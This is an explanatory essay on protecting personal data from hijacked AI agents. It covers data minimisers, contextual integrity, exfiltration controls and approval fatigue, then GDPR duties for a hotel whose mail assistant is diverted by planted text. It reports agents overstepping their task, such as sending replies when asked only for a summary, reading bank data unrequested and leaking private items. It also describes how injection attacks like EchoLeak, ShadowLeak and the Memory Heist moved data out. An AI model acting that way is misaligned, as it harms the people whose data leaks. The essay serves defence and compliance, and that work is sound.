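A data minimiser selects the personal data that an agent receives for a task. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for assistants that deal with other people or companies on a user's behalf. One language model reads the user's request and the full set of personal data and selects what is appropriate to share. A second model receives the selection and talks to the outside party.

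Suppose a guest asks the hotel's assistant to reserve a table at a restaurant. The first model might release the guest's name, phone number and peanut allergy, and withhold the passport number. If U is all the data about the guest, t the task and M the selection, then

data the attacker can obtain ⊆ M(t, U)

The first model makes its selection before the conversation starts, so the attacker's messages aren't an input to M. However persuasive they are, they can't add the passport number to the selection. If the restaurant really needs more information, the assistant has to ask the user.

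The researchers tested the design with invented user profiles. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra, then one of Google's larger models, protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. That fell to 45% after a single question in which the outside party invented a situation that seemed to justify disclosure. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97% under the same attack. The remaining errors occur when the minimiser wrongly classifies data as necessary for the task.

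These profiles consisted of labelled fields, such as "name" and "dietary restrictions", and the attacker was always the other party in the conversation. Minimising the data from a mailbox is harder because the private data and the planted text arrive in the same messages. A model that selects what to release from the unread mail would have to read the attacker's message, which could mislead it too. Ordinary code can filter more crudely, for example by passing on the sender, subject and text of each message and holding back attachments. That would keep passport scans out of the morning summary with almost no disadvantage to the receptionist.

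Later systems extend the idea. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes one that derives rules for each task from simulations and enforces them with separate filters on the incoming text, the user's data and the agent's course of action. Another system, which fills in forms, first notes who is involved, what type of data is requested and why, before deciding whether to fill in each field.

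### When a flow of data fits its setting

Minimisers need a standard for what is appropriate. Most researchers take it from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Each flow has a sender, a receiver, a person the information is about, a type of information, and conditions under which the information is passed on.

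When a guest sends a passport scan to a hotel's front desk for registration, this follows the norms of a hotel stay. If the hotel's marketing department receives the same scan, it no longer does, because the receiver and the conditions have changed. A fixed list of secret data can't distinguish these cases, because the scan is the same in both.

Agents often get such judgements wrong even without an attacker. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 models everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with messages, a calendar and a shopping list. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent also sent personal items from the same list. On average, the models leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of the 117 scenarios, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half.

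The researchers chose scenarios in which other models tended to leak, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models leak in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included it all in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Three simple interventions reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and improved the models' work, so much of this leakage seems avoidable.

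Contextual integrity offers another explanation of prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an attacker gives the agent a false description of the information flow, such as a false sender or an approval that nobody gave. If the description were true, the action would be proper. An agent that can't check such claims must either risk believing a false one or reject some true ones. For example, a guest who has lost a passport abroad may really need the hotel to send the passport scan to a new email address.

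They argue informally that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate flows. The argument holds only if the agent cannot verify the claim. The hotel can check it by phoning the guest on the number in the booking, but that makes the assistant slower and brings a person back into the process.

One of their experiments supports a simpler measure, which is to grant access by task. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. The user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied in 88.2% of cases with the claim and 85.1% without it. The claim made little difference. The main problem was that the models treated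 a request for a summary as enough to send a reply, perhaps partly because the operator's instructions allowed some replies. If access had been granted by task, the session would have had no tool for sending mail, and all these rates would have been zero.

### Controls on what leaves the session

An operator can also close the routes by which data leave, most simply by stopping programs from loading anything automatically. Johann Rehberger reported leaks through automatically loaded images to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft responded that May by adding a header that makes the browser block such images in Bing Chat. OpenAI showed little interest at the time, Rehberger writes.

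Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any page that someone links to. PromptArmor points out that if an agent replies through such an app, fetching the preview can send the stolen data as soon as the reply appears, before anyone clicks the link. Willison (2024) relays Rehberger's advice that an app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. A hotel whose staff use the assistant through several apps has to check each one.

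Many operators also restrict the agent to a list of approved sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because many reputable sites have addresses that redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found the exact address on the public web. If it has, the agent may open the address automatically. An address with a guest's passport number attached would normally fail this test. The agent then has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

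A related check compares what the agent is about to send with what it learned in the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that ChatGPT either shows the user the information it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. The check also covers searches in Deep Research, the mode that leaked data in ShadowLeak.

The test for public addresses protects against leaks of data written into an address, and OpenAI promises only that protection. The test might not stop a leak like the Memory Heist, in which the agent spelled out a name by choosing which prepared pages to open, because every address would pass if the crawler had already found those pages.

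OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks that route by turning off live browsing. ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages, and no request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server can't record which pages the agent chose. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads by ChatGPT and most images in answers. OpenAI intends it for people at particular risk and considers it unnecessary for most users.

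Even this mode has gaps. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that it doesn't change memory or affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't automatically turn off connected apps in company-managed workspaces. The page advises administrators to judge each app by what its actions can do. Reading from a trusted app can expose sensitive data to the agent but gives it no obvious way to send the data out. Writing is riskier, especially when the administrator can't be sure who will see the result. Planted text can still distort an answer, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat.

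### Why an approved destination can still leak

A list of approved sites usually contains companies' servers, which attackers can often use too. EchoLeak passed data through an approved Teams address, and the Cowork attack uploaded files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. A code-hosting site may hold a company's private files and a stranger's public page under the same domain.

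The control therefore has to check the account or audience receiving the data, not just the domain. For a mail assistant, that means approving particular recipients instead of a mail service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a check for programmers. Before the agent uploads code, the software determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the destination can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak.

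Limiting where a session can send data doesn't replace limiting what it can read, because an approved recipient can still receive the wrong data. In Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, the agent sent its message to the person the user had named, but the message included data it should not have.

### What people approve

The rule of two allows an agent all three powers if a person supervises it. The protection this gives depends on what that person sees and how carefully they look.

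Many approval prompts don't show users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had grown tired of hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

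People also approve by habit. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

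Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they do read some requests. A plan appears less often than a command, and people can understand what it would do.

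The best evidence for office work comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a travel budget. The prompts described every action in plain language.

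| How the participants supervised the assistant | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest to them | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

Participants here did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they saw few prompts and could understand them, though the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Even at best, they let through about two in five unrequested actions. The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, then usually approved the action when asked.

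The results for private data are the most relevant to a mail assistant. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 (35%) let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need. Of the 35 who set rules, 19 (54%) let it do so, 17 by approving the action when asked and two by allowing it in advance. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well they are protected.

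Approval also works differently for reading and sending. The ICO mentions agents that ask before they open certain personal information. OpenAI points out that if the assistant asks only before it sends a message, refusing doesn't undo the reading, and the data can still leave by another permitted route. Asking before both would protect more data but produce more prompts, which makes people less careful about each one. Michael and Roesner found a similar tradeoff in five commercial agents, which often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they couldn't inspect or control much.

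A hotel can make better use of its receptionist's attention by showing fewer approval prompts, with more detail in each. The summary session needs no prompts if it can't send anything. When the assistant proposes to send a passport scan, the prompt should include the guest's name, the recipient's full address and the fact that the hotel has never written to that address before. OpenAI similarly advises showing reviewers the effect, the data or system affected and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service.

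Regulators are wary of leaving the rest to the user. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision among the threats agents pose to personal data. The ICO doubts that members of the public know enough to maintain an agent's safeguards without help, especially when the agent works too fast or its tasks are too complex for them to follow. It places much of the responsibility on suppliers, who should have good controls in place before selling an agent and make sure it suits the customer's tasks.

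## What data protection law requires when an agent is hijacked

Even an assistant with limited access may leak personal data, and the hotel then has to answer for the leak under the GDPR. Suppose the hotel is in the European Union and bought its mail assistant from a software vendor, and the assistant runs on a model that another company hosts. On Monday morning, the assistant is summarizing thirty unread messages for the receptionist when text planted in one of them diverts it into emailing the attacker a passport scan that a guest sent three years ago.

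The hotel already had duties when it chose the assistant and set it up, before that Monday, and it has new ones once somebody notices the leak.

### Purpose limitation and the attacker's purpose

The guest gave the hotel her passport for registration. Sending it to a thief is plainly incompatible with that purpose, but it is less clear that the hotel has breached the purpose limitation principle.

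On one reading, the attacker is the controller for the theft. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing, and the attacker, not the hotel, chose the new purpose. The AEPD classifies prompt injection as a threat from unauthorised processing, which fits this reading because such threats arise when somebody obtains, uses or discloses data without a legal basis, consent or authorisation. A separate principle in Article 5 covers such events by requiring appropriate security, including protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing".

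On the opposite reading, an organisation that connects an agent to a mailbox is responsible for whatever the agent does with the mail. In this case, the hotel's own software did the searching and sending. Article 5 makes the controller responsible for complying with every principle and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. When the AEPD discusses records of access to personal data, it traces an agent's accesses back to the controller's chosen design, the system's configuration and the users' requests.

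For a real attack, the first reading seems better, mainly because the second would turn every successful attack into an infringement. The duty of security requires only measures that are appropriate given their cost and the state of the art, while purpose limitation makes no allowance for either. If the theft counted as the hotel's own incompatible use, a hotel with excellent security would be as much in breach as a careless one. The EU's highest court has rejected that result for the duty of security, and it would be odd to reintroduce it through purpose limitation.

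The first reading holds only if an attacker caused the diversion. In the birthday offer case, nobody outside the hotel chose the new use of the passport scans, so purpose limitation applies directly. The two cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If the hotel can't produce the planted message and show that the search followed it, there is evidence only that its assistant took a passport scan and sent it out.

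The choice between these readings affects proof more than fines. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Article 5 principles, which include purpose limitation, data minimisation and security. The maximum is half that for breaches of the more specific duties on design, processors, security measures and notification.

### Access that was too wide before the attack

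The hotel may have infringed the GDPR even before the attack, because the assistant could open every message in the mailbox when the summary required only thirty. Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection principles, including data minimisation, into a system both when choosing it and while running it. The default settings must limit how much personal data the system processes, how long it keeps that data and who can access it.

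The AEPD distinguishes effects that are certain from those that are only possible. An assistant that searches the whole mailbox for each summary is certain to process the data of people who have nothing to do with the task. The hotel has to justify this processing as proportionate, and excessive access is a failure even if nobody ever attacks. A leak is only possible, so the hotel has to manage it as a risk.

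The hotel can reasonably reply that minimisation is measured against the legal purpose, not the one sentence a receptionist typed. If that purpose is dealing with guests' correspondence, the assistant will sometimes need old messages, for instance to settle a dispute about a booking.

In its guidance, the AEPD applies minimisation to each operation as well as to the processing as a whole. In its example of an agent that replies to email, checking a reply's grammar doesn't require the recipient's name, and sending the reply requires the name but no analysis of the text. By the same logic, the hotel may keep old mail available for disputes and still have no reason to open it for a morning summary. A court wouldn't be bound by the guidance and could take a broader view of what the hotel's purpose requires. But the guidance brings the legal test close to the session purpose, which the engineers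 in the previous section also wanted to use as the boundary.

The age of the scan is a simpler problem for the hotel, because a regulator could establish a breach without knowing anything about language models. Article 5 also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. If the law on registering guests required only certain passport details, or required the hotel to keep them for less than three years, the scan should no longer have been in the mailbox.

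### The hotel, the vendor and the model provider

The hotel is the controller, and the other companies' roles depend on what they do with the data:

| Party | Usual role | A failure it might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Controller | Connecting the whole mailbox to a task that needs thirty messages |
| Agent vendor | Processor | Leaving open a known route by which data can leave |
| Company that hosts the model | Processor working for the vendor | Poor security for the mail that passes through its servers |
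| Developer that only publishes the model | Usually neither | Usually none under the GDPR, because it never handles the mail |

Article 28 allows the hotel to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Their contracts must limit them to acting on the hotel's documented instructions, require them to help with security and breaches, and let the hotel audit them. The vendor needs the hotel's authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as the company that hosts the model.

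The AEPD wants controllers to document where the data go and what role each recipient plays. It also warns that providers of online services often change their terms, or even the product, without notice, so the hotel has to keep checking after it has signed. Where the possible effects on people are serious, the agency expects evidence beyond the paperwork, such as tests and a study of incidents reported by other controllers. For a mail assistant, that study would naturally start with published attacks like EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

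The rule about documented instructions is hard to apply to injection. When the vendor's agent follows the attacker's email, it processes guests' data in a way the hotel never instructed. A processor that determines the purposes of processing counts as a controller for that processing, but the vendor did not determine them here. It probably remains a processor, though it may have failed in its own security duty under Article 32, which binds processors as well as controllers.

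If a vendor uses guests' mail to train its models for its own benefit, it chooses a new purpose. It then needs its own legal basis, and the hotel has to check whether it was allowed to hand over the mail for that use.

Under Article 82, if the hotel and the vendor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, a guest can claim the full amount from either without working out who was at fault. Whoever pays can then recover the other's share. In a case like EchoLeak, where the flaw was in Microsoft's product and customers couldn't fix it, the vendor would probably bear most of the blame. A customer could still have to explain why the assistant had access to so much data.

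### Appropriate security when attacks cannot be ruled out

Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the costs, and the nature and purposes of the processing. No defence against injection is perfect, so it matters greatly whether a successful attack proves that the measures were inadequate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question for an ordinary cyberattack in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019, the media revealed that someone had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and that the personal data of more than six million people were on the internet. Several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data or blackmail, attack or even kidnap her. A Bulgarian court dismissed her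 claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was at fault. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then put questions to the CJEU. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note in a law journal, calls the judgment the court's first specifically on those requirements.

The court held that a breach by outsiders doesn't by itself prove that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a risk management system and "in no way purports to eliminate" the risk of breaches. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. People whose data have leaked can't see inside the controller's systems, and the right to compensation would be of little use if they had to prove what went wrong there.

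National courts must judge the measures in two stages. First they identify the risks of the processing, including how likely a breach is and how badly it could affect people. Then they ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the purposes of the processing. They must examine what the controller did and how well it worked, not just what it intended.

In the hotel's case, the risk assessed at the first stage is serious. Anyone can write to the front desk, some attacks still succeed against the best models in published tests, and a stolen passport scan can be used for identity fraud. At the second stage, the hotel's weak point is the sending tool. The receptionist wanted a summary, so the hotel could have switched off sending for that session at little cost and with no loss to her. A hotel that left sending on and relied on the vendor's published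 success rates would find it hard to call its measures appropriate.

Suppose instead that the assistant was answering booking enquiries, could read only recent mail, and asked for approval before sending attachments to new addresses. The attacker wrote under the guest's name, and the receptionist approved the message after a reasonable check. This hotel has a much better case that it complied with data protection law, even though the attacker got the same document.

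The Bulgarian case is an imperfect guide because criminals broke in and took the data there, whereas here the hotel's own assistant sent the scan. That difference probably hurts the hotel more than it helps. But in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), where shop employees had given a customer's papers to the wrong person, the CJEU held that such a mistake doesn't by itself prove inadequate measures either. A hijacked assistant falls somewhere between a break-in and an employee's mistake, and in both cases the court wanted a closer examination.

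The other difference is that the hotel could have avoided the risk altogether by not connecting an agent to its mailbox. The ICO accepts that organisations lack full control over how agents behave, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. The AEPD similarly notes that using an agent is never a purpose in itself. A hotel therefore has to show that the remaining risk was acceptable for this task and these data, and can hardly defend itself by proving that no technique prevents every injection. The judgment doesn't settle how courts should weigh a risk that the controller took on for convenience.

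Evidence of good security also goes out of date. The court held that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor enough on its own. It mentioned that an independent authority's review could make such a report unnecessary, but only if the review was recent, because controllers have to review and update their measures. An assistant's model may change every few months, so a test of last year's model is of little use in judging the current one. The AEPD wants controllers to decide when an update goes into use, and to repeat their tests when something changes. It also warns against "checkbox security", which means adding measures without evidence that they work. Given how poorly the twelve defences did against adaptive attackers, a list of installed detectors would be weak evidence of security.

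### Compensation for fear

The guest may be able to claim compensation before anyone misuses her passport. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the Bulgarian case, fear of misuse after an infringement can in itself be non-material damage. National courts must check that the fear is well founded. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, someone given the papers by mistake had returned them without looking at the data, and the CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. A guest whose passport scan went to an attacker who had asked for it has better grounds for fear.

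Fear alone doesn't entitle her to compensation, because the damage must result from an infringement. The controller is not liable if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, but showing that a criminal carried out the attack is not enough. The CJEU explained that when outsiders commit the breach, the controller can avoid liability by proving that no failure of its own caused the damage. If the hotel had forgotten to update its register of processing activities, for instance, that failure would not have caused the passport leak. Keeping a scan that it should have deleted would have contributed to the leak, because deletion would have prevented it.

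Total compensation depends on how many people the leak affects. One guest who won the amount VB claimed would cost the hotel about €510. If all six million people in the Bulgarian breach had won that amount, the total would have been more than €3 billion. An operator can therefore limit how many people can sue after a single attack by restricting what each session can read.

### When the 72 hours begin

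A personal data breach is a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. Emailing the passport scan clearly qualifies. If a diverted agent deletes a booking or changes a phone number, that might also qualify, even though the data never leave the hotel.

A flaw that nobody has exploited is not a breach, so the hotel doesn't have to report it, although a warning from researchers should make it review its security. It is less clear whether an interrupted theft is a breach. If the assistant opens the scan on the attacker's instructions but the program blocks the email, the access was arguably unauthorised. If this counts as a breach, Article 33 requires the hotel to record it internally. The hotel would normally not have to notify the regulator if the scan stayed with the hotel and its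 processors, because the risk to the guest would be low.

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, even if the attack happened earlier. The breach notification guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation before that point.

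Suppose the agent sends the scan on Monday at 9:00. On Wednesday at 14:00 the guest phones because a stranger has tried to open an account with her passport, and at 17:00 the hotel finds the message in its sent folder. The 72 hours start on Wednesday at 17:00 at the latest, so the deadline is no later than Saturday at 17:00. The hotel can send what it knows by then and add the rest later.

If the vendor finds the leak first, it has to inform the hotel without undue delay. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the hotel's deadline for reporting the breach runs from when the vendor informs it, so the contract should set a time limit for the vendor and specify what it must hand over. Under the GDPR, controllers should also have measures that let them quickly establish whether a breach has occurred. A hotel that keeps no useful records may never become aware of a breach, so its deadline may never start,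 but it would find it hard to prove that its security was appropriate.

### Records that show whose data left

The notification has to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the hotel's response. Where possible, it also gives the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected. A hotel whose assistant was hijacked can work this out only if somebody kept the right records:

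| What the hotel needs to know | Record that answers it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the planted text came from | Source and content of each tool result | Vendor |
| What the assistant opened | Each search, and an identifier for each message or file returned | Vendor or mail server |
| What left, and who received it | Full details of each tool call, including recipients, web addresses and accounts | Vendor, mail server |
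| Whether the attack could continue | When the assistant saved each note to memory, and from what source | Vendor |

A partial record may not be enough to reveal an attack. The Cowork attack would not stand out in a list of domains, a search for the victim's name would not find ShadowLeak, and no single request would show the Memory Heist.

If there is no record of what data was sent out, a record of what the assistant opened still sets an upper limit on the leak. In the simplest case, the attacker can't have received anything that was never in the assistant's context window or memory. If the hotel knows that the assistant opened only the thirty new messages and one old scan, it can identify the people who might be affected. Without that record, it has to consider everyone whose data is in the mailbox, which could mean thousands of people and a much more alarming notification.

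Detailed logs create a second copy of the data they are meant to protect. The AEPD recommends recording the information an agent processes, the sources it consults and the services it uses, including inputs and outputs. But it also lists theft from logs as a threat, and recommends that logs contain only what is essential, replace users' names with pseudonyms and expire after a set period. A hotel can mostly follow both sets of recommendations by logging message identifiers instead of whole messages, since the mailbox still holds the originals. This doesn't work for web pages, because their authors can change them after the attack.

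### Telling the guests

Article 34 requires the hotel to tell the people affected, in plain language and without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The deliberate theft of a passport scan probably meets that test. Notice lets the guest watch for fraud or replace the passport. The hotel would not have to notify her if encryption had made the file unreadable to the attacker, but that exception will seldom apply here, because an assistant that can read a document usually sends it in readable form.

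Such letters are common. In a footnote to its guidance, the AEPD puts the 2025 average at four reported breaches per Spanish citizen, so a vague letter about an "incident involving an AI tool" is likely to go unread. The hotel should name the document and the date it was sent to the attacker, which again requires good records.

### The proposed 96-hour rule

EU lawmakers are considering the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that would relax the rule on notifying regulators of breaches. LexBlog (2025) explains that controllers would notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, within 96 hours instead of 72, and that the EDPB would prepare a common template. The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, confirms the longer deadline and the focus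 on higher-risk breaches. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

None of this is law yet, and as of early November 2026 no right or obligation had changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU portal for reporting incidents and prefer a national one in each country. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). National leaders asked in March for an agreement by the end of the year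 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), but that now looks hard to achieve.

The proposal would give the hotel one more day but probably wouldn't excuse it from reporting the passport theft. It would matter more for small leaks, such as the name, home town and employer that the Memory Heist extracted. Today the hotel has to report such a leak unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the proposal, the hotel might conclude that the risk was not high and tell nobody. That would save work, but regulators would see fewer of the minor cases that could show how often attackers hijack agents in practice.

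### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it begins processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people, especially if the processing uses new technology. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing, evaluate whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

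According to the AEPD, whether an agent needs an assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent, so the same agent may need one for one job but not for another. If the hotel already has an assessment for handling guests' mail, it has to review that assessment before adding the assistant. An agent working in a mailbox with passport scans and notes about guests' disabilities or allergies probably needs a full assessment, while one that only answers questions about parking probably doesn't.

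For a hijacked agent, the useful part of the assessment is a concrete description of what happens if the model follows a stranger's instructions. The hotel can plant a harmless instruction in a test mailbox, see how much of it the assistant carries out, and list what the assistant could have read and sent. The AEPD advises controllers to assume that failures will happen and to design the processing so that failures do little harm. It suggests automatic cut-offs that stop an agent when it opens or sends unusually large amounts of data. Such a cut-off might keep most of the archive from leaking, but it would not stop the agent from sending a single passport scan.

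If the assessment shows a high risk that the hotel can't sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires the hotel to consult the regulator before the agent starts processing personal data. An organisation in this position can't just document the risk and use the agent anyway.

### Guidance and enforcement

The sources used here differ greatly in legal force:

| Source | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding law in the EU |
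| CJEU judgments | Binding on national courts when they interpret the GDPR |
| AEPD guidance, February 2026 | Guidance from a regulator that also enforces the law |
| ICO report, January 2026 | Early views under UK law, with formal expectations to follow |
| Digital Omnibus | A proposal |

The AEPD's is the more practical of the two regulators' documents because it names injection as a threat and lists measures against it. A hotel that ignores the list doesn't automatically break the law, but in Spain it would have to defend its choices to the AEPD. The ICO concentrates on responsibility, purposes and transparency, and plans a code of practice on AI and automated decisions that will set out what it expects of organisations that use agents. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its courts may take later CJEU judgments into account but don't have to follow them.

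The AEPD and the ICO agree that an organisation can't shift responsibility to its agent, and they differ mainly in emphasis. The AEPD treats an agent as one more means of processing, which can improve privacy if the controller designs it well, for example by keeping sensitive records away from human staff. The ICO focuses more on the risks as agents become more independent, including "invisible processing", in which people don't know that anyone is using their data. This happens to the guest whose old scan turns up in a summary session, even without an attacker.

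Two other authorities are less directly relevant to the hotel. The EDPS, which published guidance in November 2025 on managing the risks of AI systems, supervises the EU's own institutions under a separate regulation. Turkey's regulator, the KVKK, applies Turkish law.

Enforcement may settle more questions than further guidance would. The AEPD is investigating the case mentioned earlier, in which an intruder apparently used an agent to reach personal data. Its findings could clarify what security measures regulators expect against such agents, but would probably be less useful for judging a company whose own assistant followed an outsider's instructions.

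### Private users

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Someone who lets an assistant sort their private mail therefore normally doesn't have the hotel's duties, even though the mailbox contains other people's data. If planted text makes the assistant send a friend's passport scan to a thief, the friend generally has no GDPR claim against the user.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU refused to apply the household exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who had published details about her colleagues on a public website. A self-employed person who uses one mailbox for family and clients can't rely on the exemption for the clients' data. A private user probably keeps the exemption after an attack, because publishing or stealing the data is the attacker's activity, not the household's.

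The exemption also doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to controllers and processors who supply the means for household activities. A vendor that decides what its consumer assistant remembers, which permissions it requests and how long it keeps the logs looks like a controller for at least some of that processing. The vendor's role is less clear when it only carries out the user's requests, because a processor normally acts for a controller and the household user doesn't have a controller's duties.

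This leaves the friend worse off than the hotel's guest. The guest can claim against the hotel, which must prove its security was appropriate. The friend has to pursue the vendor, possibly in another country, and may never learn of the leak because the user has no duty to report it. The AEPD leaves household use out of its guidance, though it notes that legal duties may arise there too. The ICO's view that suppliers should make their agents safe before selling them matters most for household users, because they have no data protection officer, can't negotiate their contracts, and usually don't know that their assistant can leak a friend's passport.
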